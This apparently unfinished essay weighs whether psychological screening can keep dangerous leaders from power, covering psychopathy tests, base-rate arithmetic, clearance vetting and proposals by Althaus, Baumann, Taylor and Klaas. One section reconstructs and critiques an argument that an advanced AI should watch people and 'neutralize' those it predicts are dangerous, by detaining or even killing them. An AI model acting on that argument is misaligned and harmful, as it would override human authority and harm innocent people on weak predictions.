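# Can screening identify dangerous leaders before they gain power?

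## What is being predicted and how accuracy is measured

Screening leaders for dangerousness means testing people who seek or hold high office for signs that they would use it to do great harm, and then acting on the result. Interest in the idea comes mostly from twentieth-century history. Hitler, Stalin and Mao each caused the deaths of millions, and biographers have described all three as grandiose, callous and cruel. If those traits were visible early, a good enough test might have kept these men from power. It might also have excluded many ambitious, unpleasant people who would have done no such harm. The case for screening therefore depends on whether any test can identify dangerous people and how many harmless people it would also flag.

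Discussions of screening often confuse three tasks. Measuring a trait means establishing what someone is like, for example how callous or impulsive they are. Predicting an act means estimating the chance that the person will do a particular thing. Detecting a plan means finding evidence that the person has already begun to prepare. Success at one does not guarantee success at another. A psychologist may correctly judge that a candidate is callous and still have no idea whether the candidate would start a war.

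### Which outcomes make a leader dangerous

A prediction that a leader will be dangerous can be proved wrong only if "dangerous" refers to a specific outcome. Mass killing, aggressive war and the violent seizure of power cover most of what people fear from a bad leader. Researchers and courts already have working definitions for all or nearly all of these outcomes.

The Early Warning Project's *Statistical Risk Assessment 2025-26* counts a mass killing when armed groups deliberately kill at least 1,000 noncombatant civilians in their own country within 12 months, targeting them as members of a group. The project's previous assessment, *Countries at Risk for Intrastate Mass Killing 2024-25*, reports that new episodes begin in an average of one or two countries each year. That figure includes killings by rebels as well as governments, so the people responsible did not always hold office.

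The legal definition of aggressive war comes from the Rome Statute, the treaty that established the International Criminal Court. According to the Asser Institute's *Crime of aggression*, Article 8 bis covers planning, preparing, initiating or executing an act of aggression, but only by someone who can effectively control or direct a state's political or military action. A private citizen who wants a war of conquest therefore cannot commit this crime.

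Seizures of power are a slightly worse fit. The political scientists Powell and Thyne, who maintain a worldwide dataset of coups since 1950, define a coup as an illegal and overt attempt by the military or other elites inside the state to unseat the sitting executive. They count it as successful if the plotters or their agents hold power for at least seven days. A coup need not involve violence. The definition excludes an elected president who cancels the next election and stays on by force, because that president is already the sitting executive, but anyone worried about dangerous leaders would want to include this case.

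All of these outcomes depend on power. Mass killing requires command of an armed group, a coup a position inside the state, and aggression control of a government. Althaus and Baumann (2020), who argue for screening in *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors*, accept that malevolent people are unlikely to affect the long-term future much unless they rise to power. So the prediction at issue is whether a person will do the harm if they gain office.

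Conditional predictions about what people would do in power are hard to check because most people who might take such a test will never govern. The best evidence about any predictor comes from a prospective study, in which researchers score people first and then observe what they do. For leaders, researchers could check the predictions only for the few who reach the top. Effective screening would make this harder. If a country barred everyone the test flagged as dangerous, it would never find out which of them were false positives, meaning people who would not have done the harm.

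### Psychopathy and the other dark traits

Psychopathy, a set of traits including callousness, manipulation and lack of guilt, comes up most often in this debate. Psychologists generally treat it as a personality disorder, a lasting pattern of feeling and behavior that departs from what a person's society expects and causes trouble for the person or for others. It is distinct from psychosis, in which people lose touch with reality. *Prevalence of Psychopathy in the General Adult Population* (Sanz-García, Gesteira and colleagues, 2021) traces the modern concept to Hervey Cleckley, who in the 1940s described people who seemed normal, and often charming, but had shallow emotions and no remorse. Cleckley held that many criminals are not psychopaths and that some psychopaths never commit a crime.

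The standard measure is the Psychopathy Checklist-Revised (PCL-R), which the psychologist Robert Hare published in 1991. A trained rater interviews the person, reads the case files and scores 20 items, for a total between 0 and 40. Researchers usually call someone a psychopath at 30 or above, though some use 25 to mark a high but "subclinical" level. The items fall into two factors. Factor 1 covers cruelty, grandiosity, manipulativeness and lack of guilt, while factor 2 covers impulsivity, reactive anger and a lack of realistic goals. Althaus and Baumann suspect that people who score high on factor 1 and low on factor 2 are more dangerous than those who score high on both.

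Hare developed the checklist on prisoners, and some of its items record juvenile delinquency, revoked parole and the variety of a person's crimes. A politician with no criminal record will score at or near zero on those items whatever their character, so a cut-off that makes sense for prisoners may mean something different for politicians.

Estimates of how common psychopathy is depend heavily on the instrument. Pooling 15 studies with 11,497 adults outside prisons and clinics, Sanz-García and colleagues estimated a prevalence of 4.5% across all instruments, but only 1.2% with the PCL-R. Even at the lower figure, a country with 10 million adults would have about 120,000 people above the cutoff, almost none of whom will ever be in a position to order a massacre. The cutoff is also a convention. Most of the research they review supports treating psychopathy as a matter of degree, continuous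 with normal personality, and on that view a person who scores 29 hardly differs from one who reaches the cutoff of 30.

Psychologists often study psychopathy together with three related traits, and call the four the dark traits, or the "Dark Tetrad". Narcissism is an inflated sense of one's own importance and an excessive need for admiration. Machiavellianism is the habit of manipulating and deceiving others for one's own ends, with indifference to morality. Sadism is taking pleasure in other people's pain. People who score high on one of the four tend to score high on the others. Mild forms are common, such as flattering a boss or enjoying a rival's embarrassment.

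### From traits to acts and plans

A risk instrument is a structured checklist or formula for estimating whether a person will be violent or offend. The PCL-R measures psychopathy and is not itself a risk instrument, but lawyers and clinicians have often used it as one, which has led to a long dispute. Some American death penalty cases raise the question of whether the defendant would be violent in prison. DeMatteo, Hart, Heilbrun and colleagues, in their *Statement of Concerned Experts on the Use of the Hare Psychopathy Checklist-Revised* (2020), concluded that the checklist "cannot and should not" be used to predict serious institutional violence with any reasonable precision. A published reply, *The PCL-R and Capital Sentencing*, describes the rationale for that conclusion as open to debate and recommends more research in real settings.

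DeMatteo and colleagues object to using psychopathy to predict violence, so one can agree with them and still think the PCL-R measures psychopathy well. These experts disagree even about prisoners, the population for which Hare built the checklist, and about a kind of violence that prisons record. There is much less evidence for predicting what a finance minister would do as president.

Detecting a plan relies on evidence of what a person has done and said. *Protective Intelligence and Threat Assessment Investigations* (Fein and Vossekuil, 2000) reports a U.S. Secret Service study of all 83 people known to have attacked, or come close to attacking, a prominent public figure in the United States between 1949 and 1996. The study found no profile of an assassin. The subjects were between 16 and 73 years old, almost half had attended college, and few had arrests for violent crime. Many of them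 had prepared by choosing a target, learning where the target would be, obtaining a weapon and looking over the security. None of the 43 who carried out an attack had sent the target a direct threat beforehand, but two-thirds of the attackers and near-attackers had said or written something that suggested they were considering an attack, usually to family, to friends or in a diary.

Later researchers turned such signs into checklists. *Assessing the threat of lone-actor terrorism* lists eight "warning behaviors", including "pathway" (research, planning or preparation for an attack) and "leakage" (telling a third party about the intent). The U.S. Secret Service, in *Behavioral Threat Assessment Units* (2024), tells police departments that threat assessment "is not prediction" because it aims to find and address whatever is driving a person toward violence. This seems a little too strong, since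 deciding that someone poses a risk is still a forecast, though it is based on recent conduct and usually covers only the near future.

Threat assessment also produces many false alarms. *USCP Threat Assessment Cases for 2025* (2026) reports that the U.S. Capitol Police investigated 14,938 concerning statements, behaviors and communications in 2025, up from 9,474 the year before. Fein and Vossekuil note that the overwhelming majority of cases that reach the police do not end in an attack. Agencies can tolerate these false alarms partly because their first response is often mild: an interview, a records check and perhaps a referral for help.

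The method applies only partly to leaders. Coup plotters have to recruit officers and move troops, which leaves traces. But a leader may decide on a war or a massacre years after taking office, in circumstances nobody foresaw, so there would have been no plan to find when they stood for election. Anyone screening candidates at that point has to rely on traits and past conduct.

### How to count the errors

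Suppose that 1,000 people take a test and that 200 of them are dangerous. The base rate, the share of the group that will show the outcome before anyone takes a test, is 20%. Suppose too that the test has a sensitivity of 80%, so that it flags 80% of the dangerous people, and a specificity of 80%, so that it correctly leaves 80% of the harmless people unflagged. The results look like this:

| | Dangerous | Harmless | Total |
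|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 160 | 160 | 320 |
| Not flagged | 40 | 640 | 680 |
| Total | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |

The test finds 160 of the 200 dangerous people and misses 40. It also flags 160 harmless people, because 20% of 800 is 160. Of the 320 people with a flag, then, exactly half are dangerous. That share is the positive predictive value, or PPV: the share of flagged people who really would do the harm. In general,

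PPV = (sensitivity × base rate) / (sensitivity × base rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate))

and here it comes to 0.16 / (0.16 + 0.16), or 50%.

Many people would describe this test as "80% accurate" and conclude that a flagged person is 80% likely to be dangerous. The conclusion confuses the share of dangerous people who get a flag with the share of flagged people who are dangerous. The two figures happen to agree if half the group is dangerous: the test then flags 400 dangerous people and 100 harmless ones, and the PPV is 80%. Nothing about the test has changed between the two cases except the people taking it. As the base rate drops below 20% the PPV goes on falling, and for very rare outcomes it can fall close to zero. (The 20% here makes the arithmetic easy and is not an estimate for politicians.)

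The likelihood ratio gives another way to calculate this probability. It is the rate of positive results among dangerous people divided by the rate among harmless people, here 80% divided by 20%, or 4. Before the test, the odds that a person is dangerous are 200 to 800, or 1 to 4. Multiplying these odds by the likelihood ratio gives 4 to 4, which is the same 50% chance as before. If the ratio were 1, a positive result would not change the odds.

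Most tests produce a score, and someone has to choose the cut-off above which a person is flagged. A higher cut-off flags fewer harmless people but misses more dangerous ones. For example, *External validation of a prognostic model to improve prediction of psychosis* tested a formula on the records of more than a million primary care patients. With the cut-off at a predicted risk of 0.5%, sensitivity was 84.8% and specificity was 68.4%. Raising the cut-off to 2% increased specificity to 95.4% but reduced sensitivity to 41.7%, so the formula missed more than half of the people who went on to develop psychosis. The likelihood ratio rose from 2.69 to 9.08. The PPV stayed below 2% throughout because so few patients developed psychosis.

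Because sensitivity and specificity change with the cut-off, researchers often report a single figure that covers every possible cut-off, the AUC ("area under the curve"). It is the chance that a test scores a random dangerous person above a random harmless one. *A Novel Approach to Determining Violence Risk in Schizophrenia* gives a version for criminal offending, the chance that a random offender scores above a random non-offender. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. If the scores of dangerous and harmless people both follow bell curves of the same width, the test in the example has a high AUC, about 0.88, but half of the people it flags are still harmless. The AUC does not depend on the base rate, so a study that reports only an AUC leaves out the chance that a flagged person is dangerous, which is the number that matters most to that person.

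A PPV of 50% might be plenty to justify a second interview or a closer look at someone's past. It looks much weaker as grounds for preemption, which means acting against people for something they are predicted to do but have not done.

Writers on dangerous leaders have considered three different approaches. Some, including Althaus and Baumann, want to screen people seeking high office for dark traits. In some thought experiments, an advanced AI identifies dangerous people and stops them before they act. A much older approach is to limit the powers of every office, so that less depends on the character of whoever holds it.

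## The case for screening candidates for high office

Althaus and Baumann give the fullest argument for screening. They wrote for effective altruists, who try to work out how to do the most good, and especially for those who give great weight to the far future. They argue that a dictator with advanced AI might hold power permanently, so keeping even one such person out of office could matter enormously.

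### From cruel dictators to a test

Althaus and Baumann start with the personal cruelty of the worst dictators. Stalin gave detailed instructions on how to torture his victims. Hitler ordered that the men who plotted to kill him in 1944 be hanged from piano wire and filmed. Althaus and Baumann see strong dark traits in both men, as well as in Mao, Mussolini, Saddam Hussein, Pol Pot and many others, and conclude that these traits plausibly contributed to the killing.

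They accept that the evidence can be read in other ways. Historians may notice cruelty in leaders who did great harm and overlook it in leaders who did good. They also write that fanatical ideologies have plausibly affected history much more than individual personalities have. But they think the individual leader still matters, at least in an autocracy, and point out that Khrushchev and Gorbachev broadly shared Stalin's ideology and did far less harm. (The comparison is imperfect, because by the time Khrushchev took over, the party leadership had its own reasons to want an end to the purges.) They add that tens of millions of people already work against dangerous ideologies or for political stability, so extra effort on personality may achieve more.

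People with dark traits also tend to want power, and some are good at getting it. In a violent struggle for control, anyone reluctant to murder or betray is at a disadvantage. Althaus and Baumann say only that such people "might even be overrepresented" among business, military and political leaders.

The argument for screening also holds that ordinary judgment fails to identify dangerous leaders. Clinicians usually diagnose psychopathy or narcissistic personality disorder in people who are already in serious trouble, often with the law. Someone equally callous but with good self-control has no reason to see a therapist and a strong incentive to seem kind. Chamberlain trusted Hitler far too long, and Truman thought Stalin would keep his agreements.

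Many people suspected these men early on, but Althaus and Baumann argue that the danger was not common knowledge, meaning something everyone knows and knows that everyone else knows. Without objective evidence, an accusation of malevolence sounds like slander, and the accuser risks reprisals. They therefore want a "manipulation-proof" measure, one that a clever liar cannot easily cheat. If it existed, and if people trusted it and had strong norms for using it on political leaders, it could act as "an objective arbiter of good intentions", and Hitler, Stalin and Mao would have had a much smaller chance of rising to power.

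### What the test would consist of

No test of dark traits yet exists that is hard to cheat. Most current tests are interviews or questionnaires, which a smart person can beat by lying. Althaus and Baumann consider several alternatives. Former colleagues and friends could rate the candidate, though a manipulative person may have charmed, bribed or frightened some of them. Private investigators could do extensive background checks. Brain recordings might show pleasure, or an absence of distress, when the person watches someone in pain. This last idea would need much more research. One problem is that scientists would have to develop the method on diagnosed psychopaths, who are probably unlike the people who have avoided diagnosis.

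They also concede that a government could falsely brand its opponents as psychopaths, and that personality testing might spread to jobs where it does harm. They accept that the test would penalize people for traits they did not choose and cannot change, that brain scans would judge people on something other than their behavior, and that any real test will miss some psychopaths and wrongly flag some people who are not.

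In later exchanges with readers, Althaus and Baumann narrowed the proposal. One of them wrote that a bad result should keep a person only out of highly influential positions, such as a seat in Congress or the top job at a leading AI company, and that results should generally stay private. Privacy would protect the people who fail, but it conflicts with the original argument because a private result cannot make anything common knowledge. In a more recent comment, one of the two had grown more pessimistic about technical solutions and preferred "down-to-earth" ones such as investigative journalism and support for whistleblowers.

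### Other proposals

Some people outside effective altruism also support screening, and some of them did so earlier. In *Psychopathy screening for public leadership* (2016), Clive Boddy tried to reopen a debate that had divided psychopathy researchers. He argues that psychopathic leaders make a good first impression but their leadership ends in disaster, and that screening may help keep governments out of illegal wars and crimes against humanity. His paper is conceptual and draws on historical and corporate examples, which can show that this pattern occurs but not how often leaders with the same traits did no such damage.

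In *The problem of pathocracy*, the psychologist Steve Taylor (2021) builds on the work of Andrzej Lobaczewski, a Polish psychologist. Lobaczewski lived under Nazi and then communist rule, and the Polish authorities arrested and tortured him. He used "pathocracy" to mean government by a small minority of people with personality disorders. In his account, it begins with one disordered leader, whose impulsiveness and recklessness people mistake for decisiveness and courage. Similar people join the leader, decent officials resign or lose their posts, and propaganda spreads the leader's hatreds through the population. If this is right, keeping out one such person early could prevent much more harm than that person would do alone.

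Taylor wants every government to employ psychologists to assess potential leaders. They would interview former supervisors, co-workers, schoolteachers and childhood friends about early signs of callousness, because he expects manipulative people to lie on questionnaires. He likens the present situation to requiring a test to drive a car but none to run a country. He accepts the objection that psychologists would become kingmakers and might themselves be corrupted, but considers this much less hazardous than having "no safeguards at all" on who seeks power. That overstates the lack of safeguards, because candidates already face scrutiny from parties, journalists and voters. Taylor admits that he has no clear strategy for putting the idea into practice.

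Taylor also seems unsure how hard dangerous leaders are to spot. In a shorter version for The Conversation, he calls them "easy to spot" because they are always authoritarian. Althaus and Baumann want a test because they think the most dangerous people are hard to spot. If Taylor is right, voters hardly need a psychologist to identify these leaders. But he identifies them largely by what they do in government, which is too late for screening.

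In Big Think's *Why high-ranking leaders should be psych tested*, the political scientist Brian Klaas calls for psychological screening for "the top jobs" and says anyone about to control nuclear weapons should at a minimum take a psychological test. He would keep elections, but would also ask people seeking great power what would convince them they were no longer needed. A good liar could prepare an answer. Klaas says psychopaths are between four and a hundred times more common in positions of power than elsewhere, depending on the study. That range is so wide that it is hard to say how many candidates a test would flag.

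### Binding thresholds or advice

80,000 Hours' *Risks from malevolent actors*, a career-advice page that draws on Althaus and Baumann, suggests that "non-malevolence" could become a condition of holding political office. That would be the strictest use of a test. A 2024 post by Jamie Harris, listed on the EA Forum's *Risks from malevolent actors* page, gives reasons for optimism about measuring malevolence. Harris distinguishes a binding threshold, which disqualifies anyone who scores above it whatever their other qualities, from advisory use, in which the score is one piece of information among many. A party might test people before letting them stand, before giving them a ministry, or before supporting them for re-election. Harris is most hopeful about the earliest stage, because it is easier to turn someone down than to remove them, and expects advisory use to come first.

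Harris also argues that noisy screening is probably better than none. This is plausible when the results are only advisory, since a party committee can give a weak signal little weight and look further into the person's past. It is much less obvious for a binding threshold, where a weak signal decides the matter. In an election, even an advisory result could work like a binding one, because opponents will treat it as a verdict once the public learns that a candidate has failed a psychopathy test.

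### Security clearances and nuclear weapons staff

Supporters of screening can point to jobs for which governments already vet people closely. Althaus and Baumann note that an applicant for an American top-secret clearance accepts interviews with former spouses, colleagues and neighbors, a review of psychiatric records and sometimes a polygraph test. Nobody would tolerate this for a routine job. Althaus and Baumann see a case for asking as much of people who seek the most influential posts, since people who handle secrets already have to go through it.

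About 5.4 million people were eligible for classified information or a sensitive position in October 2022, according to GAO's *Personnel Security Clearances* (2025), a report by the U.S. Congress's auditors. Refusal rates vary widely between agencies. C4ISRNET's *NSA, NGA lead in clearance rejection* (2015) reports that the National Security Agency refused 9.2% of new applicants and the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency refused 3.9%. Jones's *Security Clearance Denial Rates* lists official rates for fiscal 2015 ranging from 0.0% at the Defense Intelligence Agency to 8.5% at the CIA. Some of this variation comes from record-keeping, because the FBI and the State Department may drop unsuitable applicants earlier and not count them as denials. The Defense Department's central office recorded 1,810 denials and revocations among 836,461 cases in fiscal 2021, or about 0.2%, though that total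 mixes clearances with other kinds of vetting.

Security clearances are a precedent for asking intrusive questions about a person's life, but hardly one for turning people away because they are callous, since few refusals are on psychological grounds. Jones reports that 378 of 486 denials to defense contractor staff in 2017 cited money problems and two cited psychological conditions. From 2012 to 2018, the Defense Department's clearance office took about 2.36 million actions and refused or revoked eligibility for psychological issues alone in 12 of them. Either Althaus or Baumann also told a reader that clearances seem to screen mostly for impulsive behavior, such as crime and drug use, and would often miss a strategic person.

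Checks on nuclear weapons staff come closer. The U.S. Energy Department runs a Human Reliability Program for people with access to nuclear explosive devices and certain materials. The department's *What Is the HRP?* describes a psychological test and a semi-structured interview before a person's first certification. The interview is repeated at each recertification and the test every third year. The program also includes a supervisor's review, drug and alcohol tests, and a security review. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *10 C.F.R. Subpart A*, the program looks for people whose judgment and reliability may be impaired by, among other things, personality disorders.

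Klaas's proposal is persuasive here, because it is odd to test the technician who services a warhead and not the president who can order its use. But the program is meant to find people who may be unreliable. A callous and ambitious person can be sober, punctual and careful with procedures, and so might do well in it.

It is also hard to know whether any of these checks prevent disasters. GAO placed the clearance process on its list of high-risk government programs in 2018, partly because the government lacked measures of the quality of its investigations. Refusal rates do not show whether the checks work, since nobody learns what the refused applicants would have done. Failures are easier to see, as when Edward Snowden, who held a clearance, took classified files from the National Security Agency. Psychological checks on nuclear staff may have helped prevent an unauthorized detonation, since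 none is on record, but coded locks and the rule that two people must act together could have been enough on their own.

### The cost of a wrong refusal

The best reply to worries about false positives is that being refused one of a few very powerful jobs is a small harm. Nobody has a right to be president, and a person who fails the test keeps their liberty and income and can still take almost any other job. That harm must be weighed against the chance, however slight, of preventing a war or a massacre.

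Some made-up numbers show how strong this reply can be. Suppose that one flagged candidate in 1,000 would cause a million deaths in office, while the risk from the person who would take the job instead is one in 5,000. For each exclusion,

expected deaths avoided = (risk from flagged candidate − risk from replacement) × deaths

which is (0.001 − 0.0002) × 1,000,000, or 800. The test is wrong about 999 of every 1,000 people it flags, and excluding them all still looks worthwhile if the only cost is 999 disappointed politicians. It would look very different if the penalty were prison.

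However, the calculation depends on the difference between the two risks. If the test cannot distinguish dangerous candidates from their replacements, the difference is zero and exclusion saves no lives, no matter how many are at stake. Exclusion also harms people other than the candidate. A wrongly excluded person might have governed well, and either Althaus or Baumann told readers that he knows several people with Machiavellian and narcissistic traits to whom he would "still love to give more influence". Voters lose a candidate they wanted, and whoever controls the test gains a way to remove rivals.

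### Hiring and elections

An employer can insist on a test and turn down anyone who raises a doubt. Under American rules for security clearances, officials must resolve any doubt in favor of national security. In an election the voters are supposed to choose, so an agency that applied the same rule to candidates would overrule them before they had voted. The agency's members would also need to be independent of the government in power, which has the strongest interest in who fails.

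Another difference is the time available to correct a mistake. ClearanceJobs' *Nuclear Weapons Personnel Reliability Program (PRP) Explained* (2025) says that military staff who lose their nuclear certification can ask for reinstatement, and that the Air Force lets them request reconsideration by a higher authority. A wrongly refused technician might be back at work in a few months, but a candidate who wins an appeal after election day has still lost the election.

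A reader raised some of these problems with Althaus and Baumann, and suggested that tests would work best inside large organizations that control their own promotions, and less well in elections, where no one can enforce them. One of them replied that this seemed true, but that voters might one day demand such tests. Parties have reason to resist them. As Althaus and Baumann recognize, if ruthless leaders are better at inspiring followers and seizing opportunities, a party that excludes them may lose to one that does not.

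Screening is hardest to apply in the historical cases that motivate it. Stalin and Mao rose through revolutionary parties that fought civil wars, and neither faced a competitive national election at which an independent examiner could have stopped him. Althaus and Baumann themselves think that revolutions and political instability help malevolent people rise. A country in that condition is unlikely to have a testing agency that people trust or that can make an armed party accept its results.

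## The case for having advanced AI stop dangerous people in advance

Unlike a testing agency, an advanced AI that could watch people closely and act against them would not need anyone to accept its authority. Some thought experiments therefore go beyond screening and imagine machines, or governments equipped with them, stopping dangerous people before they do any harm. The argument for this combines ideas from several writers, each of whom endorses much less than the whole. It goes roughly as follows:

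1. A single person can cause a catastrophe.
2. New technology keeps raising the amount of harm that one person can do.
3. For the worst acts, waiting until the person acts means waiting too long.
4. An advanced AI could notice more than any police force and respond faster.
5. So an advanced AI should intervene against a person whenever the expected harm it prevents exceeds the expected harm it does.

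The last step is a rule with four inputs:

Intervene if p × H × s > C

Here p is the probability that the person will cause the catastrophe if nobody intervenes, H is the size of the harm, s is the chance that the intervention works, and C is its expected cost. That cost includes what the intervention does to the person, who may be harmless, and what it does to everyone else, such as the fear of living under such a system and the risk that somebody abuses it. If a test flags a group of people and the AI knows nothing more about them, p is simply the test's PPV. (Whether an AI could supply a trustworthy figure for p is a separate, empirical question.)

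Dividing both sides by H × s gives p > C / (H × s). Doubling the harm halves the probability needed to justify acting, so for a large enough catastrophe the rule permits action on very slight suspicion. A person could accept the first four steps and still reject this conclusion, holding that it is wrong to imprison an innocent person regardless of the calculation.

### The vulnerable world

The best-known support for the second and third steps is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white, meaning beneficial, or some shade of gray. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. Nuclear weapons were not a black ball, partly because a bomb takes several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce.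 Bostrom asks what would have happened if anyone could have set off a nuclear explosion with a battery, some metal and two sheets of glass.

Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that, if technology keeps developing, some set of capabilities will eventually make the devastation of civilization extremely likely unless the world changes how it governs itself. He defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population or a drop in world GDP of more than 50% that lasts over a decade. States cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from breaking the law, and no institution can reliably make states cooperate. People also have very varied motives, and a few, whom Bostrom calls the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilization even at great cost to themselves. He finds it plausible that this group includes more than one person in a million, which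 would be more than 8,000 people in a world of 8 billion.

Reducing their number would help little. Nobody knows in advance whether a black ball would let one person kill a million people or everyone alive, so the number of such people civilization could survive might be anywhere from zero to thousands. Bostrom suggests that halving the group might cut this kind of risk by only 5% or 10%. This assumes that each factor of ten in destructive power is about equally likely. Halving the group is about 0.3 of a factor of ten, so if the uncertainty spans four such factors, the risk falls by 0.3 / 4, or 7.5%. Bostrom makes an exception for the early years of a technology that only a few laboratories can use, when closer screening of job applicants could make a real difference.

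Bostrom discusses preventive policing, in which states monitor their citizens closely enough to intercept anyone who starts preparing an act of mass destruction. As an illustration, he describes a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everyone wears a tag around the neck with cameras and microphones, and AI interprets the recordings in real time. If it detects suspicious activity, it passes the feed to a human officer, who can ask the wearer for an explanation or send an inspector, the police or a drone. The system would cost about $140 per person per year, which adds up to less than 1% of world GDP.

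The Panopticon's tags detect plans by picking up what people are doing, which is quite different from judging their characters, and its AI does not decide whom to arrest. The Panopticon also shows a weakness in the third step of the argument. Waiting for the explosion may mean waiting too long, but there may still be time to stop someone who has started building the bomb. Bostrom notes that this depends on how long the preparations take, how visible they are and whether anyone can tell them apart from innocent behavior.

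Bostrom writes that without universal monitoring, a frightened state might jail people on predictions alone, for instance whenever "some set of unreliable indicators" suggests a more than 1% chance that a person will try to destroy a city. He expects that after a few great cities were destroyed, the public would strongly support jailing a hundred innocent people for every real plotter, which corresponds to a PPV of just under 1%. He also describes milder versions, in which the state only keeps people it weakly suspects away from the equipment needed for an attack, or makes only people on a watch list wear the tags.

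### What Bostrom endorses

In the passage about jailing innocent people, Bostrom predicts what a terrified public would accept, but he does not recommend the policy. He treats the vulnerable world hypothesis as an open question, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false. He claims that the hypothesis provides a "pro tanto reason" for stronger surveillance and preventive policing, meaning one that other reasons may outweigh. He does not judge whether these measures are justified overall, and he warns that such powers could help despots put down rebellions. As first steps, he suggests more modest measures, such as background checks in certain biology laboratories and better tracking of dangerous materials.

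Still, Bostrom treats the Panopticon as more than a thought experiment. He argues that a surveillance system would take many years to build, while a disaster might come with only days or hours of warning. A state might therefore need to build the system in advance and leave it mostly unused. He accepts that this risks "turnkey totalitarianism" but thinks the risk might be worth taking.

Bostrom's argument also applies much better to lone attackers than to leaders. When the danger comes from governments with strong incentives to strike first, he is less sure that domestic surveillance would help and thinks it equally plausible that it would make matters worse. For that danger he proposes global governance strong enough to restrain states. A dictator would also be very unlikely to wear a surveillance tag, and might well control the recordings.

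### The God Machine

In a 2012 article, the philosophers Julian Savulescu and Ingmar Persson introduced a more extreme device, the God Machine. *Moral Bioenhancement, Freedom and Reason* (Persson and Savulescu, 2016) describes it as a computer that monitors everyone's mental states and can change them within nanoseconds without their noticing. It intervenes only to prevent grossly immoral acts such as murder, torture and rape. When someone is about to decide on such an act, or has just decided, the machine makes them think better of it or forget the idea. Lesser wrongs, such as petty theft and tax evasion, remain possible.

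Persson and Savulescu argue that the machine would leave people with extensive freedom, partly because it would forbid only a few acts. They also argue that people who never come close to committing one would still act freely. Suppose you want to stay in a room and don't know that the door is locked. On their view you still stay freely, because the lock had no influence on your decision. In the same way, a person who decides against violence for ordinary reasons decides freely, because the machine did nothing.

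The authors accept that the machine removes an ability from people who would have committed a serious crime, whereas the law only threatens punishment. They argue that the absence of victims would outweigh any such loss, in a passage from the 2012 article that *The ethical desirability of moral bioenhancement* (2014) quotes.

The locked-room example works best if people do not know about the lock. Everyone would presumably know about the God Machine, since Persson and Savulescu suggest that an elected assembly could review it. This does not seem to defeat their argument, because someone with no wish to murder anybody would probably behave the same way with or without the machine. *Objections to the God machine thought experiment* raises the further difficulty that people seem unable to give themselves or others deserved moral praise for refraining from terrible acts. If the machine leaves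 no trace, nobody can be sure who refrained without its help.

Robert Sparrow, in *Better Living Through Chemistry* (2013), objects that freedom also depends on who has power over whom. He borrows the philosopher Philip Pettit's example of a slave whose kindly master never interferes. The slave can do as he likes but is not free, because the master could interfere at any time. Sparrow thinks the God Machine dominates people in the same way even when idle, since the techniques that block a murder could also control any other choice. In their 2016 paper, Persson and Savulescu instead compare the machine to the laws of a decent state, which restrict people without enslaving them.

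The safeguards Persson and Savulescu describe make the comparison with law harder to defend. The elected assembly would decide borderline cases, but there would be permanent lists of forbidden and allowed acts. If members were about to move an act off either list, the machine would interfere with their decision. Persson and Savulescu admit that this limits democracy, but reply that democracy is fallible, citing Hitler's rise in 1933. The system would still depend on whoever wrote the original lists. War would be especially hard to classify, because most leaders who start one believe, or at least say, that it is just.

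Persson and Savulescu use the God Machine to test whether most people's dislike of the idea has any rational basis. They do not propose to build it, and they do not expect one "in the foreseeable future, if ever". They claim that its interference would be justified if it worked as described. In practice, they advocate research into biomedical ways of strengthening sympathy and other moral motives. They distinguish this from the God Machine, which takes away the ability to do wrong without improving anyone's motives. Their critic John Harris is unconvinced by the distinction. In *Moral Blindness* (2016), he replies that they had originally wanted moral enhancement to be compulsory and to guarantee that nobody would choose cataclysmic acts.

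The God Machine is an easy case for the expected-harm rule because its inventors choose the inputs. It reads intentions directly, so p is close to 1. It always works, so s is 1, and the person affected loses very little. Bostrom's frightened state is nearly the opposite case. Its p is about 1% and it seriously harms each person it jails, so only the enormous size of H could justify acting. The God Machine therefore lends little support to acting on weak predictions. Persson and Savulescu argue that nobody has a right to commit an atrocity, which is a good defense of a machine that stops only people who are about to commit one, but does not help to justify jailing someone who never would have.

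### Malevolent people in control of AI

Some effective altruists also argue that keeping malevolent people from controlling advanced AI deserves attention separate from the usual efforts to prevent accidents and careless development, because a malevolent developer might try to cause a disaster, or something worse than extinction. They think keeping such people out would be useful even if researchers never learn to make AI reliably follow human values, since a system that followed a sadist's wishes imperfectly could still do terrible things.

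There are fairly strong objections to this argument, some raised by its own supporters. Ordinary security might stop many malevolent people without anyone having to identify them, and a catastrophe can happen without a malevolent person. Publicizing the danger might also give someone the idea.

If the argument is right, it supports the first two steps of the case for preemption but does little to support the conclusion. Its supporters mostly suggest background checks, tighter limits on access to sensitive information, and rules that stop any one person from making a crucial decision alone. An AI that could stop anyone on Earth would be what a malevolent person would most want to control. Sparrow raises a similar problem for moral enhancement. It would be unwise to trust a government with such technology unless it had strong democratic institutions, and a society that already had them might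 not need the technology.

### What it could mean to "neutralize" someone

People who talk of neutralizing a dangerous person may have very different things in mind, and a mistake costs far more in some cases than in others:

| Intervention | What a harmless person loses | Can anyone undo it? |
|---|---|---|
| Warning others | Privacy, trust, perhaps a job | Partly, though suspicion may last |
| Refusing help | A service, information or materials | Usually |
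| Barring from office | The chance to govern | Only for later elections |
| Detaining | Liberty | Release does not give back the time |
| Killing | Life | No |

The expected-harm rule compares each of these with doing nothing, so it might approve all of them if H is large enough. A more sensible version would choose the option with the largest value of p × H × s − C. If a quiet warning to the police would prevent most of the harm, only the additional harm that detention would prevent could justify detention.

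Unlike most ways of stopping dangerous people in advance, refusing help doesn't require a judgment about the person. An AI could refuse everyone who asks how to make a plague more contagious, whether they are a terrorist or a curious student. Bostrom similarly suggests that a few closely monitored companies could provide DNA synthesis as a service, so that fewer people would own the machines. Some legitimate researchers would lose time, but they wouldn't have to be labeled dangerous.

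Warnings need more care. A private message to a security service may lead only to an interview, but a public statement that an AI considers a candidate a likely mass murderer could end the candidate's career and might provoke someone to attack them.

Killing is the most harmful option and, against a leader, may not be the most likely to work. A successor might continue the same war or start a new one in revenge.

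## The case for limiting offices instead of judging persons

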